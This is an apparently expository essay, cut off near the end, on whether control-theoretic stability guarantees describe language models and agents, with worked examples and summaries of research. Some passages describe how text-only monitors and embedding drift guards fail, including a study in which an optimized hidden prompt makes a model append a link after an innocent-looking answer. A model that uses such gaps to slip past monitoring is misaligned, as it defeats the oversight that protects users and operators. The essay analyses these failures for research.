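# Can control-theoretic stability guarantees describe language model behavior?

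## What does a stability guarantee say, and what does it need?

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to steer systems that change over time, such as aircraft, power grids and robot arms. Many of its central results are theorems about stability. In a typical one, if the system evolves by a certain rule and the shocks that hit it never exceed a certain size, then it will end up within a known distance of its target and stay there. Engineers can often calculate that distance before building the system.

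A large language model is a program that continues text. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers have used the equations of control theory to describe these models and the software agents built on them, hoping its theorems will carry over. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, claims that treating a model as a control system permits an analysis of its stability, "thereby ensuring bounded, reliable outputs". But bounded outputs are not necessarily reliable, and even boundedness follows only from premises that have to be checked. The theorems are not in doubt, but judging whether a given language model meets their conditions requires knowing how a model produces text and exactly what the theorems assume.

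### How a model writes, and how an agent closes a loop around it

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes them for readers trained in control. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding map turns each token and its position into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with an attention step, which moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. It compares queries with keys, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted sum of the values to each vector. In a model that generates text, each position uses only itself and earlier positions. A small network then transforms each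 vector separately. The vectors inside the network are called hidden states or activations.

After the last layer the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores q into probabilities p:

p(i) = exp(q(i)) / [exp(q(1)) + exp(q(2)) + … ]

A decoding rule then selects the next token, usually by a random draw. Two common rules limit the draw, either to the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling) or to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (top-p sampling). The program appends the token to the text and repeats the process on the longer text until the model produces a special end token. The context is all the text that a prediction depends on. It includes what the model has already written, so even a plain chatbot runs in a loop with its own output.

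An agent adds a second loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's Codex CLI, an agent that writes and changes software on the user's own machine. InfoQ's summary of the design, *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), explains that the surrounding program takes the user's input, has the model generate either a reply or a tool call (a request to run other software), and manages the context. If the task is to repair a program that fails its tests, the model requests a test run, and the surrounding program runs the tests and adds the error messages to the context. The model continues from there, and when its output changes a file on disk, the next test run will produce different error messages.

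"Time" can therefore mean layers, tokens or turns of an agent loop. A theorem about one of these clocks need not hold for another.

### State, input, disturbance, output

Control theorists write a system that moves in steps as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)),  y(t) = h(x(t)).

Here x is the state, the set of quantities that, with future inputs, determines how the system will evolve. The controller chooses the input u but not the disturbance w, which the theorems usually assume is limited in size. The output y is what an observer sees. For an aircraft, x includes altitude, speed and attitude, u is the positions of the control surfaces, w is the gusts, and y is the instrument readings.

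If x is a system's state, two situations with the same value of x must develop identically when the same inputs and disturbances follow. A paragraph's toxicity score doesn't meet this requirement, because two paragraphs with the same score can continue quite differently. The score is an output, or more exactly a readout, which is a function that turns text or hidden states into a number. What should count as the state of a language model is a separate question.

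One small system will do for everything that follows. Let e be an error, the gap between where something is and where it should be, and let it evolve as

e(t+1) = 0.8 e(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ 1.

At each step a fifth of the error disappears and a new disturbance of at most 1 comes in.

### Lyapunov stability

The oldest definitions of stability for a system without disturbances go back to Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 dissertation. IEEE's *Lyapunov Methods* distinguishes three grades. A resting point is stable if trajectories that start close enough to it remain as close as one likes. It is asymptotically stable if they also converge to it, and exponentially stable if they converge at least as fast as some geometric sequence. With the disturbance set to zero, the error in the example is e(t) = 0.8^t e(0), so zero is exponentially stable. If the factor were 1 instead of 0.8, the error would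 stay wherever it started, and zero would be stable only in the weakest sense. If it were 1.02, the error would grow by 2% a step and be about seven times as large after 100 steps.

We can rarely just read off a formula for e(t), but Lyapunov's method doesn't need one. It uses a function V of the state that is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step. If such a function exists, the system must run down towards the resting point, as a marble does in a bowl. In the example, V(e) = e² works because each step multiplies it by 0.64.

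V is a certificate, a checkable object whose existence proves the guarantee. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) separates the certificate from the proof rule, which is the list of conditions the certificate must satisfy. The conditions refer to the system's dynamics, so checking them in full requires a model of those dynamics. They must also hold at every state in the region the guarantee covers. Abate notes that engineers usually build Lyapunov functions by hand, guided by the system's physics. Mechanical energy is the standard candidate. It is hard to see what could serve as a candidate for a network trained on text.

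### Input-to-state stability

Now let the disturbance back in. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

e(t) = 0.8^t e(0) + w(t−1) + 0.8 w(t−2) + 0.64 w(t−3) + … + 0.8^(t−1) w(0).

No disturbance exceeds 1 in size, so everything after the first term adds up to at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, a geometric series with the sum 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Hence

|e(t)| ≤ 0.8^t |e(0)| + 5.

An error that starts at 20 is below 7.2 after ten steps and below 5.3 after twenty. The 5 is the ultimate bound, meaning that wherever the error starts, its size is at most 5 plus an amount that shrinks to zero over time. The error need not settle any closer to zero, since it settles at 5 if w equals 1 at every step.

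The proof depends on three premises. The first is that the factor is below 1, which makes the first term shrink toward zero and gives the series a finite sum. The second is the limit on w, which is the 1 in front of every term of the series. If w can reach 2, the ultimate bound becomes 10, and if w has no limit, there is no bound, even though the system itself has not changed. The third, which is easy to overlook, is that the same rule applies at every step and at every size of error. The table gives the same calculation for other factors.

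| Factor | Ultimate bound if \|w\| ≤ 1 | Error of 1 after 100 steps, no disturbance | Error after 100 steps from zero, w = 1 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | about 0.0000000002 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 0.00003 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 63 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 100 |
| 1.02 | none | 7.2 | 312 |

A short experiment can't reliably distinguish the systems in the last rows. After ten steps of constant pushing from zero, the system with factor 0.99 reaches 9.6 and the one with factor 1.02 reaches 10.9, but only the first has a stability guarantee.

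The general property is input-to-state stability, or ISS, which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, arrives at it by replacing the straight-line estimates of the linear case with curved ones. For a system in steps, with its target at zero, the definition reads

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |w| so far).

The function β grows with the initial distance and falls to zero as time passes. The function γ is zero when there is no disturbance and increases with the disturbance's size. In the example, β(r, t) = 0.8^t r and γ(s) = 5s.

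A linear system that settles without disturbance also stays bounded under a bounded disturbance, but a nonlinear system may not. Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, gives the continuous-time example dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)w. With w = 0, the state decays exponentially. With w held at 1, the right-hand side becomes x² − x + 1, which is never less than 3/4, and the state goes to infinity in finite time. Even a disturbance that fades to zero can make the state grow without limit. When w = 1/√(2t+2), for example, a state that starts at √2 follows x(t) = √(2t+2). Transformers are also nonlinear, so showing that one settles when undisturbed would not establish how it behaves under a disturbance.

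ISS has its own certificates. *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (Sontag, 2021) gives a discrete-time version, in which the function V must decrease whenever the state is large compared with the disturbance. In the running example, V = |e| works, because 0.8|e| + |w| is smaller than |e| whenever |e| exceeds 5|w|. Sontag also cautions that ISS theory is "never the whole story", because an application needs good estimates of β and γ. For example, a factor of 0.999 still gives a valid ISS system, but its ultimate bound is 1,000, which doesn't help if an error of 50 is already a disaster.

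The examples so far have had no controller. A controller can change the factor that multiplies e at each step. UC Berkeley's *Discussion 7A* (2022), a course exercise, covers this for a nearly identical system with the factor 0.9. In the unstable case, adding a control input u gives e(t+1) = 1.02 e(t) + u(t) + w(t). If the controller applies u = −0.22 e, the factor drops to 0.8 and the ultimate bound is again 5. But the controller has to measure e. If its measurement can be wrong by up to 2, it adds a disturbance of up to 0.44 at every step, and the ultimate bound rises to 7.2. If it measures a quantity that is only correlated with e, the proof no longer applies.

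### Contraction

Contraction compares trajectories with one another, so it doesn't need a target in advance, unlike ISS, which compares a trajectory with a target. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (Davydov and Bullo, 2024) defines contraction in discrete time through the Lipschitz constant of the update rule, the largest factor by which a single step can stretch the distance between two states. If that constant is ρ < 1, the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at least as fast as ρ^t, and all trajectories converge to one resting point.

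If two runs of the example have different starting errors but the same disturbances, the disturbances cancel when we subtract one run from the other, so the gap between the runs is multiplied by 0.8 at each step. Runs that start 10 apart are about 1.1 apart after ten steps. If the disturbances also differ, by at most 1 at any step, the gap is eventually at most about 5, by the same series as before.

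The premise must hold for every pair of states, because the Lipschitz constant is a maximum over all of them. Testing a thousand pairs gives only a lower bound on the constant, since the worst pair may be untested. However, the definition permits any suitable measure of distance, so a system that seems to expand in ordinary distance may contract in another.

Contraction is also not always desirable, because the starting point of a contracting system has less and less effect on its state over time. This is useful in an autopilot, but a language model's starting point includes the user's question, which should continue to affect its output.

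### Staying inside a region

Often a system only needs to avoid unsafe states, not approach a particular point. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) frames safety as never leaving a safe set. A set is invariant if every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside.

The usual certificate is a barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, state the condition for systems that move in steps. For some fixed α between 0 and 1, every step must satisfy

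h(next state) ≥ α h(present state).

After t steps, h is then at least α^t h(x(0)). This bound may become very small but can't become negative, so the system never leaves the set. Unlike a Lyapunov function, h can rise and fall inside the set.

In the example, let h(e) = 5 − |e|. The next error is at most 0.8|e| + 1 in size, so the next h is at least 4 − 0.8|e|, which equals 0.8(5 − |e|). The condition therefore holds with α = 0.8, and an error that starts within 5 of zero stays within 5. The interval from −4 to 4 is not invariant, because a disturbance of 1 can move the error from 4 to 4.2. A designer cannot make the safe set any size they like, because the dynamics and the disturbance determine which sets are invariant. With the factor 1.02 and no controller, no bounded interval around zero is invariant.

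### When the disturbance is random

The guarantees so far assume a hard limit on w. Engineers often model noise with a bell curve instead, which has no largest value, so absolute guarantees are no longer possible. Cosner and colleagues point out that under unbounded random disturbances, a system that runs forever will leave any bounded set with probability 1, because a large enough shock will eventually arrive. One can still bound the probability of leaving within a fixed number of steps, K.

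The tool is the supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is at most its present value. By Ville's inequality, if such a quantity W is never negative, the probability that it ever exceeds a level λ is at most its expected starting value divided by λ. For example, a gambler in a fair or unfavorable casino who cannot go into debt has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding more than ten times the initial stake.

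*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) contains a short proof that turns this into a safety bound. Suppose h never exceeds B and satisfies the barrier condition on average, so that the expected next h is at least α times the present one. Define W(k) = B α^(−K) − α^(−k) h(x(k)). Because h stays at or below B, W is not negative during the first K steps. Because of the barrier condition, W does not rise on average. And if the system leaves the safe set, h becomes negative and W exceeds B α^(−K). Ville's inequality then gives

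probability of leaving within K steps ≤ 1 − (h(x(0))/B) α^K.

In the example, suppose w is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the safe set is |e| ≤ 20, and the error starts at zero. With h = 20 − |e|, the condition holds on average for α = 0.96. The formula then bounds the probability of leaving the safe set at about 33% within ten steps and about 98% within 100 steps. The real probability is practically zero, since 20 is twelve standard deviations from the error's usual value. A valid guarantee can therefore carry very little information, which becomes clear only when the bound is calculated. Here, a better choice of h would give a much tighter bound.

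This version averages over disturbances produced by chance, which the proof by Cosner and colleagues takes to be independent draws from one fixed distribution. It seems a natural fit for text because a model that samples its tokens is a random system, but users can also word messages to cause trouble. Abate distinguishes random disturbances from those an opponent selects, and such messages belong to the second kind.

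### Four tests

Control engineers have long worried about the gap between mathematical results and physical machines. In a lecture, Stein (2003) complained of "the increasing worship of abstract mathematical results" at the expense of attention to their physical consequences. The gap is wider for language models because there are no laws of motion to start from. Four questions help distinguish claims about a deployed model from claims about an idealized one.

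1. Can anyone measure the state on the deployed system? The bound of 5 was a bound on e, and the controller that rescued the unstable case had to read e at every step. Abate describes the AI components in engineered systems as black boxes, known only by what goes in and what comes out. If the theorem concerns hidden states, someone who sees only text can neither apply the controller nor notice when the bound fails.

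2. Has anyone checked the premises on that system? A factor below 1 has to hold wherever the system may go, and the guarantee is gone if the factor turns out to be 1.02. Measurements on one small model are evidence about that model. A fitted equation that predicts ten steps well may still have the wrong factor, as the comparison of 0.99 with 1.02 showed.

3. Do the inputs it will meet fall within the assumed disturbance bound? For an aircraft there are records of gusts, in meters per second. Text has no such unit. A theorist can define the size of a message as a distance between vectors and assume that it stays below 1, but users may paste in anything they like, and a single w of 100 moves the error in the example by 100.

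4. Does the bounded quantity track something people care about? An altimeter error of 5 meters means the same to the pilot as to the theorist. In work on language models the bounded quantity is often a distance between activations or the score of a classifier, and its link to truth, harm or usefulness needs evidence of its own. A model that prints the same word for ever has settled down perfectly well.

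## What is the state of a language model, and who can measure it?

A stability theorem concerns a system's state, so anyone who applies one to a language model must first decide what the state is. Researchers have used at least five things: the full context, the hidden states, an embedding (a single vector that a model computes from a whole text), a score from a classifier or judge, and the condition of the world outside the model. The state has to determine what comes next, and someone has to be able to measure it. Because the theorems bound distances between states, those distances should also correspond to meaningful differences.

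| Candidate | Who can read it | Does it determine what comes next? | Does distance mean anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | The provider; users and auditors often see only part | Yes, up to the random draw | No agreed measure |
| Hidden states | Anyone who runs the model | Yes, up to the random draw | Depends on arbitrary coordinates |
| Embedding of the text | Anyone who has the text | No | Follows wording more than meaning |
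| Classifier's or judge's score | Anyone who has the text and the scorer | No | Only on the scorer's own scale |
| Outside world | Nobody in full | For an agent, jointly with the context | Often, in meters, dollars or files |

### Three time scales

The choice of state depends on what counts as a step. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, distinguishes three clocks. On the depth clock a step is one layer, and the state is the set of hidden states of all the tokens:

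x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l)), with a different function f_l at every layer l.

On the training clock a step is one update of the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and the weights are the state. On the generation clock a step adds one token y to the context s:

s(n+1) = (s(n), y(n+1)), with y(n+1) drawn from the model's probabilities for the context s(n).

The clocks are nested, since each new token requires a full pass through the layers and each agent turn spans a series of generated tokens.

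A pass through the network has between 6 and about 100 layers, so theorems about long-run behavior don't apply to it, and Farid replaces long-run notions with finite-time versions. A proof that training converges is about the weights and doesn't establish what the trained model will write. The weights stay fixed while the model writes, so a guarantee about its text has to hold across the steps of generation.

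### The context

If each generated token counts as one time step, the obvious state is the full context. Given the weights and the decoding rule, the context determines the probability of every possible next token, and therefore of every continuation. The random sampling of each token acts as a disturbance, and new user messages and tool results act as inputs.

The provider can read all of this, but a user often can't. Many commercial chatbots put a system prompt, instructions the user does not see, before the conversation. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that also keep hidden information about a person they serve repeatedly and assemble some of it for each request. The visible answer doesn't contain this information, although the agent's choices can reveal some of it. An outside auditor sees only the logs the provider hands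 over.

Farid points out that the context gets longer at every step, so the chain never returns to an earlier state. Even when a model keeps repeating a sentence, its state changes, because the context contains ten copies of the sentence, then eleven, then twelve. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models, Farid found that the gap between the logit of the repeated token and that of its best competitor widens as the repetitions accumulate, before it levels off. The model's chance of leaving the loop therefore falls even though its most recent words are the same each time. "Equilibrium" here can describe only a projection of the state onto the recent tokens, and that projection doesn't determine what comes next.

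If the context window has a fixed size and the software drops the oldest token whenever it is full, the number of possible contexts is finite but very large. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,024, so the number of full windows has more than 4,800 digits. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) proves that, with a finite number of contexts, the chain has a unique stationary distribution, a fixed set of long-run frequencies for the possible contexts, and that reaching it takes more steps when the window is larger. These frequencies don't depend on the prompt, and the chain reaches them only after the prompt has stopped mattering, so they are of little use for predicting how the model will answer a particular question.

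### The hidden states

Hidden states look more like the x of control theory, since they are vectors of real numbers. The context determines them. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that they also determine the context in standard text-generating transformers. With probability one over the random initial weights, different prompts give different vectors at the last token. They also compared the vectors from 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model they tested. Their algorithm recovers a prompt from one layer's hidden states by trying tokens at each position until the vector matches. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, each 20 tokens long. The context and the hidden states therefore carry the same information for anyone who can read both.

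The state should include more than the newest token's vector, because the model also reads the earlier tokens' vectors to compute the next token. The newest vector does identify the whole prompt in principle, but two prompts with nearly equal vectors may continue very differently, for instance if one contains an instruction that applies only later. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes the model's evolution by a fixed-length window of hidden states but studies mainly the newest one.

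The provider can record a model's hidden states, and so can anyone who downloads an open model. Users of a commercial service can't, and an auditor needs special access. Even then, the auditor may not find what they are looking for in the vectors. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations, to predict how badly a model would do on each token. On average across 14 models, 60.3% of the signal the probes found was also present in the model's output confidence. The remaining signal was present in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters but not in the versions with 3 and 8 billion. Carmichael calls this "observability", but the term is narrower here than in control theory because it covers one target and only linear readouts.

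Some language models, such as Mamba, carry a fixed-size internal state from token to token. Nosrati and colleagues see these state-space models as the route to a rigorous internal analysis. Textbook observability fits them more directly than it fits other language models. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) interprets high observability in Mamba to mean that the internal state is strongly reflected in the logits. A user who receives only text sees neither the internal state nor the logits.

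### What a user can infer from the text

In control theory, two starting states are indistinguishable if they produce the same outputs at every measured time. A system is observable if it has no such pairs. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*. They first took the state to be the last c tokens. If the model's loop involves only ordinary text, after c outputs the whole state consists of tokens the user has seen. The proof takes a few lines because the result follows almost directly from this definition of the state.

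The situation changes when the provider adds something hidden. Suppose a user sends a prompt p and sees the output tokens u(1), …, u(τ). Different sequences of hidden outputs (the vectors from which the decoding rule picks tokens) may decode to those tokens. The set of indistinguishable trajectories contains every such sequence that some permitted hidden setting can produce after p. The model is observable for p in τ steps if this set has only one member, whatever tokens the user sees. Liu and colleagues measured the largest such set as a share of all the trajectories that the hidden settings could produce. They used sentences from movie reviews as user prompts, always chose the most probable token, and followed the output for up to 100 tokens. Their four model types differ in what is hidden.

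| What the user cannot see | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1: one ordinary token in front of the conversation | 35% | 20% |
| Type 2: one fixed vector, the average of ten random tokens | 70% | 15% |
| Type 3: how many top-ranked tokens (1 to 20) a one-step memory stores | 80% | 30% |
| Type 4: the same number, for a memory that averages over all earlier steps | not observable | not observable |

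For Type 1, Liu and colleagues tried 100 hidden tokens, so the 35% means that about 35 of them led GPT-2 to write exactly the same text. This is partly unsurprising, because a single stray token often doesn't change which word is most probable. A real system prompt is much longer and would usually affect the output more. A user can also ask revealing questions. When they optimized the user prompt to expose the hidden token, the largest indistinguishable set in GPT-2 fell to 1% of 1,000 candidates. But the optimized prompt could contain arbitrary vectors, which users can't type into a chat window.

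A demonstration in the same paper matters more for stability. A user asks LLaMA-2-7B whether large language models are dangerous. The model begins with the same long, sensible explanation whether its hidden prompt is harmless or one that the researchers optimized, but with the optimized prompt it then sends the reader to a link. No monitor that reads only the text could have told the two cases apart before the link appeared.

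GPT-2 dates from 2019 and LLaMA-2-7B from 2023, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to current systems. The closest newer experiments try to reconstruct the input from the output. In *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), Skapars, Manino and colleagues did this with full access to the weights of a 33-million-parameter model. From 100 tokens of output text, they found the exact input in 16.7% of cases, although the inputs were at most three tokens long. The figure rose to 69.0% when they also had the top logit at each step, and to 94.1% with all the logits. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the search recovered no ten-token inputs, even with the logits. A different search method might find some of the inputs this one missed. Still, a user who sees only text has much less information than a provider who sees the probabilities.

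### No agreed distance

In *Taming AI Bots*, an early paper that treats text as the state of a controlled system, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) note that tokens cannot change continuously and that a mixture of two tokens is generally not a token. Counting changed words does not reliably measure how much the meaning has changed, because adding a single "not" can reverse an instruction, while a complete paraphrase can preserve its meaning.

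Another option is the distance between the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, tested this on 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot, each with 50 rewordings that changed one token. They measured how much each rewording changed the probabilities for the first token of the reply. On Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary Euclidean distance had a rank correlation of 0.21 with that change, while a distance they computed from the model itself reached 0.84. This distance adds up how much the next-token probabilities change along a straight line from one prompt to the other.

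This is a large improvement, but the calculation needs the model's weights, takes too much compute for the largest models, and covers only the first token of a reply. The result can also violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Stability proofs rely on this rule, as does the bound of 5 in the earlier error system.

Distances between hidden states depend on the coordinates used to describe them. Picozzi (2026) points out in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to a layer's vectors and undo it later without changing any output, even though the distances between the vectors change. Suppose every layer of a network stretches distances by a factor of less than 10. If we divide the vectors by 10 after the first layer, by 100 after the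 second, and so on, and let each layer compensate for the division before it, then every layer brings any two vectors closer together. The network is now contracting across its layers, but it writes exactly the same text as before. A claim that activations contract, or a measurement of how fast small changes grow, therefore means little until the researcher has justified the choice of distance measure.

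Picozzi proposes to compare what the model would write next. The Fisher–Rao distance between two sets of next-token probabilities p and q is

d(p, q) = 2 arccos[√(p(1)q(1)) + √(p(2)q(2)) + …].

The distance between two contexts' next-token distributions is zero if the distributions agree and reaches its maximum, π, if no token is possible under both. It doesn't depend on the coordinates of the hidden states. It also varies less between models than the distance between middle-layer activations does. Picozzi used each of ten models to rank pairs of contexts from near to far, and the average rank agreement between models was 0.88 with the first distance and 0.62 with the second.

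Fisher–Rao distance is probably the best-founded distance available, but it compares only the probabilities for the next token. Liu and colleagues optimized their harmful hidden prompt so that the next-token probabilities would stay close to those under the harmless prompt until the link appeared. The Fisher–Rao distance between the two conversations would therefore have been small until then.

### Embeddings and scores

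Embeddings are popular for monitoring because anyone who has a text can compute one. Software usually compares two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a "drift guard" in a working agent system, which was meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original. The alarm was triggered by a similarity below 0.60. Frias tested the guard on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it caught none. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and its similarity to the original was 0.9608.

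The audit covers one deployed system, and the test sets are small and come from a single annotator. Embeddings do capture some meaning. When Frias matched the pairs for shared wording, the two best of nine embedding setups separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well. But people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two and paraphrase it by changing nearly every word, so in practice similarity mostly reflects wording. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from another embedding model. Two versions of a sentence about grant funding, one with "may" and the other with "may very well", had a similarity of 0.96. After one of them was negated, the similarity rose to 0.98.

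Even an embedding with a better distance would still be an output. Akrout and Wilson (2026), in *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*, treat embeddings as outputs of a hidden internal state. They prove that two systems can evolve very differently while snapshots of their outputs look almost the same. A simple case is the pair

e(t+1) = 0.9 e(t) + w(t) and e(t+1) = −0.9 e(t) + w(t),

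where w is normally distributed with variance 0.19. In both systems e settles into a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. But in the system with the factor 0.9 it wanders slowly, and in the one with −0.9 it changes sign at most steps. Single readings can't separate the two, however many one collects, whereas a sequence of readings can.

A classifier or judge reduces the text further, to one number, which is also only a readout. Distances between scores depend on the scale. A change from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to a probability but multiplies the odds by about ten. The score's meaning also depends on who built the scorer. Soatto and colleagues define a meaning as a class of sentences that an external classifier treats as equivalent, and they accept that two human annotators may classify a sentence differently.

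### The world outside

For an agent, the state of the whole system is the context together with whatever parts of the world can affect later observations. *NeSyFS* (2026) describes agent tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the environment has a state that the agent can't see directly, each action changes that state, and the agent receives a text observation that reveals part of it. If a coding agent reads a file and a colleague then edits it, the agent's context stays the same, but the next test run will come out differently. *Sparsity Is Necessary* (2026) accordingly treats the vector that an agent works from as a compressed history that at best approximates a belief, meaning a probability for each state the world might be in.

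Nobody can read the full state of a language model agent and its environment. But some parts of the environment, such as an account balance, the files in a folder or the position of a robot arm, are easier to measure than anything inside the model. Distances between these states are in ordinary units, so a developer can set margins on an agent's actions.

### When a score falls and the system does not settle

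Suppose a developer monitors a score s, say the toxicity of a chatbot's latest reply, and sees it fall. Let z stand for something that the score omits, such as how far the conversation has come to accept a harmful premise. They evolve as

s(t+1) = 0.8 s(t) + z(t),
z(t+1) = 1.2 z(t).

This is the earlier error system, except that the disturbance is now a hidden variable, z, that grows by 20% a step. If the score s starts at 10 and z at 0.01, the score drops to 1.2 after ten steps and 0.74 after fifteen, then rises past 5.9 at step 30 and reaches 37 at step 40. Someone who saw only the first fifteen steps would probably think the system was exponentially stable.

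The score was never a Lyapunov function, even while it was falling. It is zero whenever the toxicity is zero, whatever the value of z, so it can't distinguish the resting point from other states with zero toxicity. It also rises from s = 0 and z = 0.01. If z didn't affect s, the score would fall forever while z grew without limit, and a developer who saw only the score would never detect that growth.

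One can reply that engineers control systems like this all the time. A thermostat reads one temperature and knows nothing about the temperature inside the walls. That works because the walls settle down by themselves. In general, whatever the controller can't see has to be stable without help, or else the measurements have to reveal it. The standard check for a linear system, which *When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* (2025) attributes to Kalman, is whether the observability matrix has full rank. In the example this matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 1), which are independent, so the system is observable. Indeed, two successive scores give z exactly:

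z(t) = s(t+1) − 0.8 s(t).

A controller that is given z and can act on it could stop the growth early. If z doesn't feed into s, the rows are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0) and the rank is 1, so no amount of data on the score will be enough to determine z.

The estimate of z depends on knowing the 0.8 and on measuring s accurately. If each score can be off by 0.1, the estimate can be off by 0.18, which is eighteen times the starting value of z. z would take about 16 steps to exceed that error, and by then the score has already begun to rise.

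*Belief-Guided Inference Control for Large Language Model Services via Verifiable Observations* (2026) applies this approach to a language model that it treats as a black box. The hidden state is the reliability of the model's default answer to the current request. The controller extracts a few signals from that answer, updates its belief about the reliability, and decides whether the request warrants a stronger method. This requires a model of how reliability changes from request to request and how it affects the signals. Physics supplies the corresponding equations for a room, but someone has to fit them to data for a language model. If a hidden instruction has not yet affected the text, the data contain no trace of it to fit.

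## Do small changes die out or grow as a model writes?

A proof by contraction requires any two nearby runs to move closer together at every step. Researchers have begun to use tools from chaos theory to measure whether this happens in language models.

### The Lyapunov exponent

Suppose two runs of a system start a tiny distance δ(0) apart, and after t steps their distance is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ(0) e^(λt).

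Small differences die out if λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is negative and grow if it is positive. In the error system used earlier, the factor 0.8 gives λ = ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 and the factor 1.02 gives λ ≈ +0.02.

A chaotic system has a positive exponent, stays within bounds and never settles into a repeating cycle. An error that grows by 2% a step also has a positive exponent, but it isn't chaotic because it grows to infinity. A simple chaotic system repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Its exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69. After ten steps, 0.3000 becomes 0.2000 and 0.3001 becomes 0.3024. The gap has grown about a thousandfold, but both numbers always stay within the interval. A system can therefore have an invariant set and still fail to contract.

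The exponent is strictly a long-run average. For a limited number of steps K, Farid uses a finite-time version,

Λ = (1/K) ln σ,

where σ is the largest factor by which the K steps together can stretch a very small difference. If Λ is positive, a difference of size δ reaches size 1 after about ln(1/δ)/Λ steps.

Distances between hidden states depend on arbitrary coordinates, as the previous section showed. The long-run exponent is largely unaffected by the choice of coordinates when the same rule acts on the same space at every step. A fixed change of coordinates can distort the first and last distances only by a limited factor, so its effect on the average vanishes as K grows. An exponent measured across layers can still depend on the coordinates.

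### A change that waits and then jumps

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They always took the most probable token, so that sampling noise could not make two runs diverge. They then added a random vector of length 0.00035 or 0.0004 to the prompt's embeddings, a change no user could make by typing. They chose lengths large enough to stand out from the rounding error of 16-bit arithmetic but small enough to leave the first token of the reply unchanged. They tracked the distance between runs with five measures, one that compares single vectors and four that compare whole stretches of a trajectory.

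About 90% of the pairs followed the same pattern. At first, both runs choose identical tokens and differ only in their hidden states. That difference may shrink, which makes the finite-time exponent negative. Then, at some step, two tokens have almost equal logits. For example, if the top token leads by 0.01 and the hidden-state difference shifts the gap by 0.02 toward the other token in one run, that run picks the other token. The two contexts now differ by a token, which affects every later prediction, and the distance between the runs grows quickly until it levels off.

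The researchers found that exponential curves generally fit the data poorly, so they used a more robust measure, the number of tokens until the two runs first differ. They still describe the behavior as having the signatures of chaos. The sensitivity is clear, at least for this one model, but the label is harder to defend, because any threshold can turn a small change into a jump. Rounding to the nearest whole number is not chaotic, for example, yet it sends 2.499 to 2 and 2.501 to 3.

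A further experiment limited attention to the most recent w tokens. With w = 1, no information could pass between positions, and the runs never separated. With very small windows, they separated almost at once. With intermediate windows, they again never separated, because identical new tokens filled the window and displaced the altered prompt. Only large windows, which still included the altered prompt, led to a late but consistent split. The perturbation is therefore more like a small constant disturbance than a one-time change that the model amplifies afterwards, because the model attends to the altered prompt at every step. A contracting system would keep two such runs a small distance apart indefinitely.

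### Which parts stretch a difference

*Chaos in reason* also computes the largest factor by which each part of the network can stretch a small change. The results were qualitatively the same in a second model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

Attention can amplify a small change in its input at every layer. Attention computes a weighted average of values, and the input change affects that average in two ways. The input change alters the values themselves, but an average of changes can't be larger than the largest of them. It also alters how much weight each position gets, and this effect has no such limit. The small network that follows attention in each layer can amplify changes too.

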